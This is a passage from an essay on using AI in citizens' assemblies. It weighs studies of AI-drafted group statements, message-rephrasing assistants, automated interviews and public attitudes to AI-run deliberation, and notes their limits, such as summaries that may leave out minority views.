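Landemore's first stage depends on AI to collect and combine opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested such a system in Britain. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticise it,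 and the system writes a revised version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. When participants compared the AI's statements with those of human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards. Successful statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

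This is good evidence that AI can quickly write an acceptable compromise. But writing the final statement takes little of an assembly's time. The French members spent most of their seven weekends learning about climate policy, questioning experts and arguing. Tessler's system could not check facts, and participants exchanged opinions through it instead of talking to one another. A group can therefore agree on a statement faster without understanding the subject better.

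Other experiments have used AI to support conversations between people. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control and had an AI assistant suggest more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, though participants' views on gun policy did not change systematically. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a recent assembly in Seoul where 50 randomly chosen residents deliberated on climate policy while AI sorted and summarised comments from other citizens. This gives an assembly more opinions to consider while leaving people to weigh them.

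AI can consult people very quickly if they do not need to talk to each other. Landemore reports that Anthropic's automated interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. However, the interviews reached only the company's customers, who did not have to answer each other's objections. Some functions of slow procedure, such as catching errors and winning the consent of people who lose a decision, depend on such exchanges.

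AI that summarises opinions may also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and captured less of the world's moral diversity. If a model left out a minority's objection, members of that minority might not know until the final text appeared. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly.

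Using AI to run a citizens' panel may change who takes part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans about deliberation run either by people or by AI. Respondents were less willing to join the AI version and expected it to be worse, but those with favourable views of AI were less put off. An AI-run assembly on the pace of AI could therefore deter many of the people who most want AI to slow down.
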